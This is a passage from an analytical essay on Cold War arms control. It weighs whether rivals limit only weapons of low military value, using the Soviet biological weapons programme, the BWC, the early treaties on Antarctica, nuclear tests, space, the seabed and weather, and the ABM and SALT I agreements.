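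This comparison still supports the weak form of the low-value argument. The superpowers gave up biological weapons, the less useful of the two, 21 years before chemical weapons and without inspections. They agreed to the chemical ban only with inspections and after their relations had improved. The comparison is also consistent with the strong form, but only because the CWC came so late. By 1993 chemical weapons had little military value for the United States, so the treaty does not show rivals limiting a weapon that both thought important. The evidence for Moscow is thinner. Russia declared about 40,000 tons of chemical agents under the treaty, the largest stock in the world, and it is hard to tell from that figure whether its generals still had plans for them.

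## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

When the Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to enlarge the programme the treaty would outlaw. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Communist Party's approval of a "massive expansion" to the end of 1971, when the United States was destroying its own stocks. The low-value argument explains the American decision fairly well, but it also requires that Soviet leaders thought the weapons were of little use, and the expansion suggests they did not.

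The main scholarly account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), an 890-page history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They relied mostly on interviews with scientists who had worked in the programme, along with memoirs and Russian journalism, because the Russian government still keeps most of the official files secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, warns that even the scientists who were managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. The history therefore has much stronger evidence about the laboratories' work than about the purpose of the weapons.

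### Biopreparat and the wider programme

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928. It developed weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and several other diseases, but by the late 1960s research had stalled. One cause was that few Soviet microbiologists understood modern genetics, because Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on Soviet biology. Meanwhile, Western scientists were developing genetic engineering, which might make germs hardier, deadlier or resistant to antibiotics.

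According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, dates its founding to a Central Committee directive of 1973, the year after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian industry that made drugs and other microbiological products, and its plants did make many such products. But its first head was a general, its managers were officers on loan, and its main customer was a directorate of the Defence Ministry. Its institutes included one for molecular biology at Koltsovo, with more than 3,000 staff, and one for applied microbiology at Obolensk, with 1,200.

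Biopreparat was one of four parts of the programme. The Defence Ministry had institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of agriculture and health ran other facilities. Scientists developed weapons against people under the codename Ferment and against crops and livestock under the codename Ekology. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the military plant at Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. The army then moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

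The Soviet military kept some stocks but relied heavily on being able to make more. Seven or eight plants held equipment in reserve, some of it idle inside working civilian factories, and a plan reportedly specified how much of each agent they would make when ordered. According to Leitenberg, together they could have started producing thousands of tons within a year.

The evidence for these and other figures varies in quality.

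| What is counted | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry laboratories | 5 | Soviet declaration to other BWC members, 1987 |
| Staff at 12 declared facilities | At least 6,000 | Russian declaration, 1993 |
| Biopreparat | 25,000 staff, including 1,000 scientists, in 18 institutes; also five plants | Russian newspapers, 1992–93 |
| All research, development and production sites | 40 to 50 | Leitenberg and Zilinskas, mostly from interviews |
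| Agents tested along with delivery systems by 1990 | 13 | Leitenberg and Zilinskas, mostly from interviews |
| Wartime production | Thousands of tons within a year of an order | Leitenberg and Zilinskas, mostly from interviews |

The number of sites seems fairly certain, since the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also gives about fifty centres that devoted all or part of their work to the programme. The number of people is much less certain, because the Biopreparat figure includes workers who made ordinary medicines, and outsiders don't know what share of the staff worked on weapons. In late 1994 American military intelligence still put the workforce at between 6,500 and 25,000. A Russian general had claimed in 1992 that only 400 scientists were involved, which Leitenberg considered too low even for that year.

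Defectors gave Western governments much of their early information. The best known is Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who left in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. Defectors knew the laboratories first-hand, but like the other scientists they had little access to military planning, and some of the more dramatic stories about the programme lack support. Leitenberg, for example, found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles.

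### Discovery, admission and renewed denial

From 1984, the US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but it had little idea how large the programme was. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* cites a former head of the US National Intelligence Council, who called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. In 1986 the Soviet ambassador assured the other BWC members that his country had no biological weapons and did no research aimed at producing them.

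The deception began to fail in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates this to March and Leitenberg to late October.) Pasechnik described a network of nominally civilian laboratories that the Soviet declarations had left out. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme, and between May 1990 and July 1991 they raised it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but Leitenberg cites Politburo documents that show he knew about it. Meanwhile, according to Russian press reports, managers removed the special equipment from the idle production lines, destroying some and storing the rest elsewhere.

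President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in stages. In January 1992 he mentioned "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he issued a decree forbidding further work that broke it. That September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories. But Yeltsin left the officers who had run the programme in their posts, and the talks on visits broke down in 1996 before any Western inspector had seen the Defence Ministry's sites. Western aid did help convert the Biopreparat institutes to civilian work. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia returned to the position that Soviet research had always been defensive.

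The US State Department (2025) concludes in its annual compliance report that Russia still has an offensive programme, and that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cites costly renovations at the former Zagorsk institute, incomplete declarations and a law against disclosing the programme's history. This evidence fits an offensive programme but does not prove that one exists, since a government might also renovate and conceal a defensive laboratory. The State Department may have better evidence that is classified. Leitenberg in 2014 and Zilinskas in 2016 were more cautious, writing that outsiders could not know what went on inside the closed military institutes.

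### How much the armed forces valued the weapons

The Soviet Union took biological weapons much more seriously than the United States ever had, judging by money and staff. Biopreparat alone had a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Leitenberg estimated that the Soviet research programme was at least ten times the size of the American one at its peak. The American biological research budget had been falling for five years before Nixon's decision, whereas the Soviet programme grew most after the treaty.

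The weapons ready for use were less impressive than the research. The air force had spray systems for medium bombers, as well as cluster bombs. In 1990 the stocks still consisted of natural strains, despite nearly two decades of genetic engineering. Neither delivery system could reach the United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China.

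Hardly any direct evidence has emerged about Soviet war plans. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed could only guess or repeat what officers had told them. They thought biological weapons had a role in three of the five kinds of war the General Staff considered. After an all-out nuclear exchange, or during a long nuclear war, contagious diseases could kill survivors while other agents destroyed crops and livestock. In a war with limited use of nuclear weapons, germs could sicken the defenders of ports, airfields and supply depots and leave the facilities intact for advancing Soviet troops. Many of the scientists named China as the main target, because its huge population worried Soviet planners and the two countries had fought along their border in 1969.

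The weapons seem poorly suited to starting an epidemic among American survivors, because the bombers could not reach Chicago to spread plague there. Zilinskas himself describes this capability as theoretical. The attacks on European ports and airfields are more plausible, because the Soviet Union had suitable aircraft and germs would have had an effect that explosives could not.

Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about strategy, and the two volumes of results do not mention biological weapons. Zilinskas attributes the omission to secrecy, since very few people on the General Staff had clearance for the programme. He is probably right, but the rest of the war plan is also unlikely to have depended on a weapon that so few planners knew about. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* goes further and doubts that the Soviet Union had any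 doctrine for using biological weapons in battle.

One of the planners, General Andrian Danilevich, said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived, but that the Soviet Union could not concede American superiority in them and so matched every American type. If the General Staff thought about biological weapons in the same way, it may have built them mainly to avoid falling behind. This is only an analogy, though, and Danilevich was speaking after the Cold War.

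The Soviet Union also had much the same substitutes for biological weapons as the United States. In the late 1960s some Defence Ministry officials complained that the biological programme was not "solving problems" and that growing nuclear strength made it unnecessary, much as Nixon's advisers were arguing. According to Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, the military command considered closing the programme down. The substitutes may have been less suitable against China. Zilinskas suggests that nuclear weapons would have been a clumsy and politically risky response to large numbers of Chinese troops crossing a 4,300-kilometre border at many points.

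By the late 1980s, the military was resisting any attempt to close the programme. Officers lied about it to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and in 1992 they advised Yeltsin to keep it going. Their resistance may not mean that the programme had military value, because the same officers had been breaking a treaty for years and had good reasons to avoid an investigation. An American official who dealt with the problem offered a simpler explanation in 1995, that "it was easier for them to keep going than to change".

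Secrecy limited how much the weapons could add to Soviet power, because Moscow could not deter or bargain with weapons it denied having. Koblentz (2003) points out in *Pathogens as Weapons* that biological weapons depend heavily on surprise, because an enemy who knows what to expect can prepare medical defences. The weapons could therefore have been central only if Soviet war plans relied on them, and the evidence for that is weak. They were probably marginal, though the Soviet government spent far more on them than one would expect if they were.

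### Who wanted them, and why

Zilinskas mostly credits the expansion to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind, and colleagues later said he had little interest in weapons and saw them as a way to get money for research. They quoted him as saying that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential backer.

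The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who ran the biological programme for the General Staff. Smirnov did believe in the weapons. Other officers wanted to close the programme, so he needed a reason to keep it going, and genetic engineering gave him one. The Politburo left most military decisions to the Defence Ministry, so he and Ovchinnikov had to persuade only a small group of people.

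This explanation fits the timing well, because the expansion followed soon after Ovchinnikov is said to have sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. But it depends heavily on second-hand evidence. Pasechnik, who described the memorandum, had never read it, and much of what Zilinskas writes about debates inside the General Staff is inference. Lobbying also cannot fully explain why the programme lasted, since it continued after Smirnov retired in 1985.

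Ovchinnikov and Smirnov probably argued that the Americans were doing the same thing. Security officers told laboratory staff that the United States still had an offensive programme, and some scientists found these briefings crude. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained about the "superficiality" of the tour. Soviet leaders seem to have imagined that the United States had moved its weapons work to universities and drug companies, much as they were preparing to hide their own behind Biopreparat.

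American intelligence had encouraged Soviet suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst who specialised in the Soviet Union, brought the affair to wider attention. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

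Accounts differ on how much harm the deception did, even within Leitenberg's own work. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes him and Zilinskas as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the false reports led Moscow to make more anthrax but did not affect its decision to cheat. Leitenberg supports his later view with interviews with former officials and Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that never mention the deception. The papers are weak evidence because the earliest dates from fifteen years after the decision.

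There are better reasons to doubt that fear of American cheating was the main cause. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when neither the United States nor Germany had one. Garthoff found an index entry for a Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match American chemical and biological work, but the United States still had an offensive programme then. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had closed it, even if they told their subordinates otherwise. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was being done. Some officers and scientists seem to have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, and that belief seems to have been useful to anyone who wanted the Soviet programme to grow.

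The best evidence on why Moscow signed the treaty comes from Arkady Shevchenko, an adviser to the Soviet foreign minister who later defected. The political leadership wanted to respond to Britain's proposal for propaganda reasons, but the military refused to give up its stocks or accept any international control. According to Shevchenko, the generals said to go ahead and sign, because without inspections "who would know anyway?" His memoir came out in 1985, seven years before Yeltsin's admission, so later revelations cannot have shaped his account.

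When Shevchenko asked defence officials why they opposed inspection so firmly, they also told him that it would reveal both how far the weapons had developed and that the Soviet Union was ready to use them. The secret at risk was the banned weapon itself, unlike in Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, so no limited form of inspection would have solved the problem.

The low risk of detection explains how the Soviet Union could sign and cheat, but not why it wanted biological weapons. In 1996 Leitenberg could not find a satisfactory reason. Between 1987 and 1992 the Soviet and then the Russian government agreed to give up modern missiles, thousands of tanks and all deployed naval tactical nuclear weapons. He thought each of these mattered far more than biological weapons, yet the military kept the biological programme. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the low-value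 argument. Some officials told him that ending the programme would have meant confessing to the violation. Leitenberg thought this a poor argument, since continuing only made the eventual disclosure worse.

Politburo papers show that in November 1986 officials proposed destroying the stocks and keeping the rest of the programme. This would have given up little, because stored germs do not last long and a state with idle factories can replace them. The proposal suggests that influential people in Moscow valued the option of making biological weapons in a future war more than the weapons already in storage. A cheap and secret option can be worth keeping even if nobody has a detailed plan for using it.

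### Counting the treaty as a success

One way to fit the Soviet programme into the low-value argument is to say that the two sides valued biological weapons differently. American leaders thought they could do without them, while Soviet leaders thought the weapons might one day be useful enough to justify tens of thousands of staff. But then only the United States met the condition that the argument sets for both rivals, and the BWC would be a counterexample to the argument's strong form, as long as a signature counts as agreement.

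The second explanation is that the Soviet signature shows nothing about what the weapons were worth. A government loses nothing by promising to give up a weapon if nobody can check, and it may gain some goodwill. If so, the United States accepted a treaty without inspections because the weapons had low military value, and the Soviet Union signed it because there were no inspections. Shevchenko's account supports this explanation, which requires no guess about what the General Staff thought. This explanation also suggests that the Soviet military would probably have refused a BWC with serious inspections, however little use it had for the weapons.

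A defender of the strong form can reply that a promise made in bad faith is not really an agreement to limit anything. That seems fair, and it removes the counterexample. But the defender then can't cite the BWC as a case of two rivals limiting a weapon that neither wanted, because the Soviet Union did not limit its programme.

The better reply is that American restraint was real. The United States destroyed its stocks, converted its plants and let Soviet officials and foreign journalists see some of the results. It did not resume making biological weapons when it began accusing Moscow of cheating in 1984, or when Pasechnik revealed the scale of the cheating. Spending on biological research rose by more than 500 per cent between 1980 and 1986, which led some Americans to ask whether it was still purely defensive, but no evidence has emerged of a secret return to offensive work. If a superpower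 learns that its main rival is building a weapon and still chooses to do without it, it must think it has little need of that weapon. This is good evidence that the low-value argument explains American behaviour.

The BWC may not deserve the credit for ending the US programme, because Nixon had renounced biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed it. The treaty may have made it harder for a later president to reverse his decision. It also made the Soviet programme illegal, which gave Washington and London stronger grounds in 1990 for demanding that Moscow stop. The US Senate later made some financial aid to Russia depend on progress towards compliance with arms control agreements. This pressure had some value, but it came almost two decades after the treaty was signed and depended on a defector and on Russia's need for money.

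Reclassifying the BWC would do little damage to the weak form of the argument, though its supporters would lose the example they cite most often. In the tally based on Scharre and Lamberth's list, counting the treaty as a failure would leave ten successes out of eleven for low-value things, still far better than the two out of eight for high-value things. If we also decide that Soviet leaders valued the weapons, the treaty moves to the mixed group and the low-value group has no failures.

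## Treaties on Antarctica, nuclear tests, space, the seabed and weather

The Cold War treaties on Antarctica, nuclear tests, outer space, the seabed and the weather, which date from 1959 to 1977, fit the low-value argument better than the BWC does. Some Americans complained at the time that these agreements were too easy. Firmage and Henry wrote in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975) that negotiators had banned weapons from places where there was "scant evidence that anyone intended deployment", while leaving the great powers fairly free to continue the main arms race.

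Each treaty also left something out, and the omissions are as informative as the bans.

| Treaty | What it forbade | Did an armed service want it? | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests | Very little | Military ships, aircraft and staff that support science |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Yes, both sides were testing in the atmosphere | Underground tests |
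| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | The US Joint Chiefs wanted the option of an orbital missile defence | Long-range missiles, military satellites, the Soviet "fractional" orbital bomb |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | The same weapons on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast | The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option | Submarines and the sensors that detect them |
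| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Hostile techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | US forces had seeded clouds in the Vietnam War | Fog clearing, research, smaller effects |

Of these treaties, the Antarctic Treaty required the armed forces to give up the least. In 1946–47 the US Navy sent about 4,700 men to Antarctica, partly to practise working in extreme cold, but it could do that in the Arctic, where it was much more likely to fight the Soviet Union. The treaty let armed forces keep supplying scientific stations, which was most of what they did in Antarctica.

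### Underground tests

Nuclear testing is different, because both superpowers were already doing what they agreed to stop. In 1962 they carried out 175 tests between them, more than in any other year, and many were in the atmosphere. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved their testing underground but did not slow it down. By the standard counts, the United States carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962 and another 730 before it stopped in 1992, so its average rose from about 17 tests a year to 24. The Soviet Union carried out 221 by the end of 1962 and 494 afterwards, the last in 1990, and its average rose from about 16 a year to 18.

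The test ban did limit the armed forces. Neither side could test its largest bombs underground at full power, and the American military could no longer test how high-altitude nuclear explosions would affect missile defences. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground testing programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests.

The difficulty of verification explains the exemption for underground tests better than their usefulness does. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow had offered two or three inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and Washington had lowered its demand to seven. In the summer of 1963 they gave up on a complete ban and prohibited only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

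American officials went on discussing a complete ban. According to an official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency held by the LBJ Library (2025), the Joint Chiefs said in the mid-1960s that they did not oppose a "truly effective" ban with adequate verification. Their statement may not mean much, since a military service can safely agree to a ban on a condition it doesn't expect anyone to meet.

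Later events suggest that the value of testing mattered too. Firmage and Henry note that both superpowers consistently opposed a Canadian effort to limit the number and power of tests. Large explosions are easy to detect from a distance, so verification was a poor reason to refuse a limit on power. At a summit in summer 1974, the United States turned down a Soviet proposal for a complete ban, calling it unverifiable and objecting to its escape clauses. The two sides agreed instead to a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

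### Sensors on the seabed

In the seabed talks, the United States openly narrowed the treaty to protect military systems it was already using. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military activity on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. This would have outlawed the American sensors on the ocean floor that listened for Soviet submarines. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a negotiating history from the Federation of American Scientists, records that the United States regarded such systems as essential to its defence. The American draft, presented that May, covered only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The final treaty adopted the Soviet 12-mile limit but covered only the weapons listed in the American draft.

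The Joint Chiefs opposed even the narrower ban, for reasons set out in a paper forwarded by Ware (1969) in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. They thought the United States might later need seabed weapons to maintain its nuclear strength, though they did not claim to need any at the time. They also thought a ban would favour the Soviet Union, which had more land for its missiles and less access to the deep ocean. If the president overruled them, they wanted the treaty to cover only weapons fixed in place. The Chiefs lost, as their own staff had expected, according to *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin of the National Security Council*.

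The Soviet draft offered mutual inspection of seabed installations. The Pentagon had long wanted an inspection clause in every arms control agreement, but it opposed this one. According to Ware, this was because nobody could carry out a meaningful inspection in deep water. The Joint Chiefs added that the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviet Union probably had little or nothing to inspect. Later in 1969, the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* stated that Washington would accept a "right to verify" only if it gave nobody access to installations.

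The transparency–security trade-off did not prevent agreement here because countries would have gained so little by cheating. American negotiators argued that one or two hidden weapons would not be worth the trouble, and that a useful number would require large structures that other countries would notice.

They also said that nobody could verify a complete ban on military activity. That was probably true, but the wish to protect the sensors is enough to explain why the United States refused one. It kept the equipment its navy depended on and gave up weapons it did not have. The negotiation is better evidence for the low-value argument than the BWC, although the American records contain less about why Moscow agreed.

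### The bomb that went part of the way round

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. Nine months after the signing, McNamara (1967), in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a weapon that would come very close to doing this. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back. The fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS, would enter an orbit about 100 miles up and fire a braking rocket before completing one orbit, only about three minutes before impact. It could fly under some American early-warning radars or avoid them by coming from the south.

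McNamara thought the Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) was a poor weapon. It carried a smaller warhead than the same missile could deliver on a normal ballistic path, and it was too inaccurate to destroy missiles in silos. The United States had considered building one some years earlier and decided against it. He supposed that the Soviet Union wanted to catch American bombers on the ground at their 40 or so bases, and he said that new radars would restore about 15 minutes of warning. The LBJ Library's *Military Significance of Soviet FOBS* (1967), a set of White House papers, considers an attack that would pin American missiles in their silos with nuclear explosions overhead. Spurgeon Keeny, who wrote the covering note, expected newer missiles to be less vulnerable to this.

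McNamara also said that FOBS was legal because the Soviet Union had promised only to keep warheads out of "full orbit", though the word "full" does not appear in the treaty. Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, whether or not it does so. Keeny agreed with McNamara that FOBS was legal, but for different reasons. He argued that nobody had evidence that the tests carried nuclear warheads, that the treaty did not ban testing, and that its purpose was to stop states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat.

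The State Department then told its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* attributes this position less to a close reading of the text than to Washington's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1968.

This exemption doesn't quite fit the idea that drafters protected whatever they found useful. The Americans interpreted the treaty loosely to allow a rival's weapon, which they could accept because they thought it nearly worthless. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* argues that this interpretation also protected American nuclear-armed interceptors, meant to destroy missiles and satellites in space. This seems doubtful, because the interceptors would not have gone into orbit, so Article IV probably did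 not cover them.

The treaty did ban a bomb that would circle the Earth until its owner decided to use it. McNamara thought this even less useful than FOBS, because it would give the enemy more warning and a chance to destroy the weapon first. But the Joint Chiefs did want one kind of orbital weapon, a nuclear-armed missile defence. According to *Bombs in orbit*, they had sought a loophole for it in a UN resolution of 1963, and the wording of Article IV closed that loophole. In June 1967, after a newspaper reported that the Pentagon was planning such a system, the State Department concluded that the system would breach the treaty. So the drafters did not exempt everything that an armed service hoped to build, though this system was only a plan.

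The Joint Chiefs complained in 1966 that the United States had no way to check for nuclear weapons in orbit, yet American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if the space treaty required access to satellites. The administration decided it could accept the uncertainty. A single hidden bomb would not upset the balance of power, and a programme large enough to do so would be extremely hard to conceal.

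### Making rain over Laos

American forces used weather modification in war before the two superpowers agreed to ban it. They seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, to try to lengthen the rainy season and make the roads impassable. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* dates the first trials to October 1966. According to Lethbridge News Now, aircrews made 2,602 flights and used 47,409 seeding cartridges between 1967 and 1972.

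It is unclear whether this produced much rain. A later report to Congress described its success as doubtful and the results as impossible to verify. Thomas Malone, who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on weather modification, told the U.S. Senate in 1974 that the military might have exaggerated the results, as civilian rainmakers often did, and that secrecy kept scientists from checking them.

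The campaign shows that commanders thought rainmaking worth trying, but not that they depended on it, since they averaged fewer than two flights a day and were also bombing the same roads heavily. The VVA Veteran reports that the State Department approved the operation only on the understanding that it would end if it became legally or politically controversial.

In 1974, three years before the convention, the US Department of Defense reviewed the whole field in *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*. The study called the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain, which scientists understood best. The armed forces had only two working programmes, both for clearing fog. The study did identify possible future uses, such as disrupting radio and missile warning by disturbing the upper atmosphere. It also described a comprehensive Soviet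 programme and recommended more research to avoid technological surprise.

The convention allowed both the fog clearing and the research. It would probably have prohibited a repeat of the campaign in Laos, because the negotiators understood "widespread" to mean an area of several hundred square kilometres. The Americans formed their low opinion of weather modification by trying it in a war and studying it afterwards, so the treaty did not cause that opinion.

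### Did the early bans prevent anything?

Supporters of these treaties can accept most of this and still think the treaties useful. In 1969 Nixon said a seabed agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Few people have much to lose from a ban on a weapon that is not yet in service, and neither side knows which of them would gain more from the weapon. Monitoring is also easier, because a single deployed example is a violation. If this is right, an early ban may keep a weapon from ever becoming valuable, as may have happened with blinding lasers.

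The Joint Chiefs' objections to the Seabed Treaty support Watts's point that uncertainty about a weapon's value is a reason to resist banning it. But presidents can overrule officers who are protecting a weapon that might prove useful much more easily than officers who are protecting an existing fleet.

The best evidence that an early ban achieved something would be a programme that a government cancelled because of it. The test ban comes closest. It took effect soon after the superpowers' busiest year of testing and kept both from returning to atmospheric tests. The State Department's objection to an orbital missile defence is weaker evidence, because nobody had begun to build one. In the case of the seabed, the Joint Chiefs themselves said that current programmes were not the issue.

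France and China did not sign the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, so the treaty prohibited something that nuclear powers still wanted. France also stayed out of the Seabed Treaty, but it put its missiles in submarines, and there is no evidence that it ever put any on the seabed. The Seabed Treaty therefore probably prevented very little.

The Antarctic Treaty's effect is harder to judge. Britain and Argentina claim overlapping parts of the continent, and in 1982 they fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia without extending the war into the treaty area. The treaty may have helped prevent that, though neither country had much in Antarctica worth fighting over.

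Pressure to leave or get round a treaty would suggest that it had begun to restrict something a state wanted. No state has withdrawn from any of the five. In 2024, however, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to be placed in orbit, which Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Russia denied it. If the accusation is true, Russia now wants a weapon banned by a treaty that required the superpowers to give up almost nothing in 1967. American officials also say that China has tested a version of FOBS that releases a hypersonic glider, and they expect Russia to develop one too. Under the American interpretation of 1967, both countries could deploy FOBS without leaving the treaty.

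## Limits on strategic nuclear forces and conventional armies

Between 1972 and 1991, the two blocs signed several treaties limiting long-range nuclear missiles or tanks. Neither superpower thought its missiles were marginal, and Soviet plans for a war in Europe depended on tanks. The strong form of the low-value argument implies that the blocs would never have agreed to limit either weapon, so a defender has to show that the terms spared whatever each side valued most, or that the two sides were no longer rivals when they signed.

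### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, restricted weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. Each side could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union already had one around Moscow. On paper the United States gave up more, because in March 1969 Laird had proposed a system called Safeguard with a dozen sites.

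One reason to accept limits was fear of an offensive race. In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure both to build missile defences and to build more missiles that could get through Soviet defences. The Soviet Union would then feel it had to do the same, he wrote, and both countries would face "colossal costs" without being much safer. This reasoning holds even if missile defences are useful, because the race starts when each side takes the other's defences seriously enough to build more missiles.

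Americans disagreed about whether missile defence would work. Cameron notes that critics attacked Safeguard as expensive and technically infeasible. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American advantages in electronics and computing would eventually produce a system far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. But they faced opposition in Congress, where the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard in August 1969 and the vice president had to break the tie.

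In the account given in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Pentagon's position shifted with what Congress seemed willing to fund. By the autumn of 1969 Laird and Packard had given up on twelve sites for the time being and wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the two that Congress had approved. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted the principle at once. When the Senate seemed more willing that summer to pay for sites that defended missile silos, Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent most of a year retreating from this, first to two for one and finally to equality.

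Laird and Packard valued missile defence just as much when they supported strict limits as when they opposed them, but their expectations of how much Congress would fund had changed. This counts against the low-value argument, since the government limited a weapon that its own defence secretary thought very promising. But the ABM Treaty is a weak counterexample, because the United States gave up sites it probably would not have built anyway.

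Soviet motives are harder to reconcile with the argument that low military value is a precondition for cooperation. According to Cameron, missile defence worried Moscow more than any other subject in the talks. Soviet leaders seem to have wanted limits because the American system might work.

The Pentagon also kept the option of building missile defences later. The treaty banned testing and deployment of more exotic defences but allowed research on them, and American officials insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The United States used that clause to leave in 2002, when it wanted defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying at the time.

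### Why a freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded

The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, froze the number of missile launchers on land and on submarines for five years. It allowed the United States 656 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union 740. They could raise these limits to 710 and 950 by dismantling older launchers in exchange. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had many more.

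The United States had proposed something similar in 1964, a freeze that would have held long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. Coe and Vaynman compare the two negotiations as a matched pair. They argue that the freeze failed because neither side could safely accept the inspections it required, and that SALT I succeeded because satellites had made inspections unnecessary.

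There is good evidence that inspection was a problem for both sides in 1964. American officials worried that Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of US warheads and about the decoys that helped them get past defences. They concluded that factory inspections were not in the American interest, but that they could not check Soviet compliance without more access. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, though at one stage it proposed its own inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them.

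The terms of SALT I also fit this explanation. The freeze was mainly about missiles, but SALT I limited silos and submarine launch tubes. Satellites could reliably count these but not missiles in storage, which is apparently part of why the negotiators chose to limit launchers.

But satellites are a less convincing explanation of why an agreement became possible at all. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, more than three years before the United States proposed the freeze, and later improvements were a matter of degree. The balance of forces changed far more. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which was the other reason Moscow rejected the freeze. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States, so a freeze would preserve its lead.

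Both changes happened between the two negotiations, so comparing the negotiations can't separate their effects. Satellites probably made the American government willing to sign without inspections, while the Soviet build-up made a freeze acceptable in Moscow. The second change involves military value, but not in the way the low-value argument suggests. Soviet leaders became willing to stop adding launchers once they had caught up, though they valued missiles no less than before.

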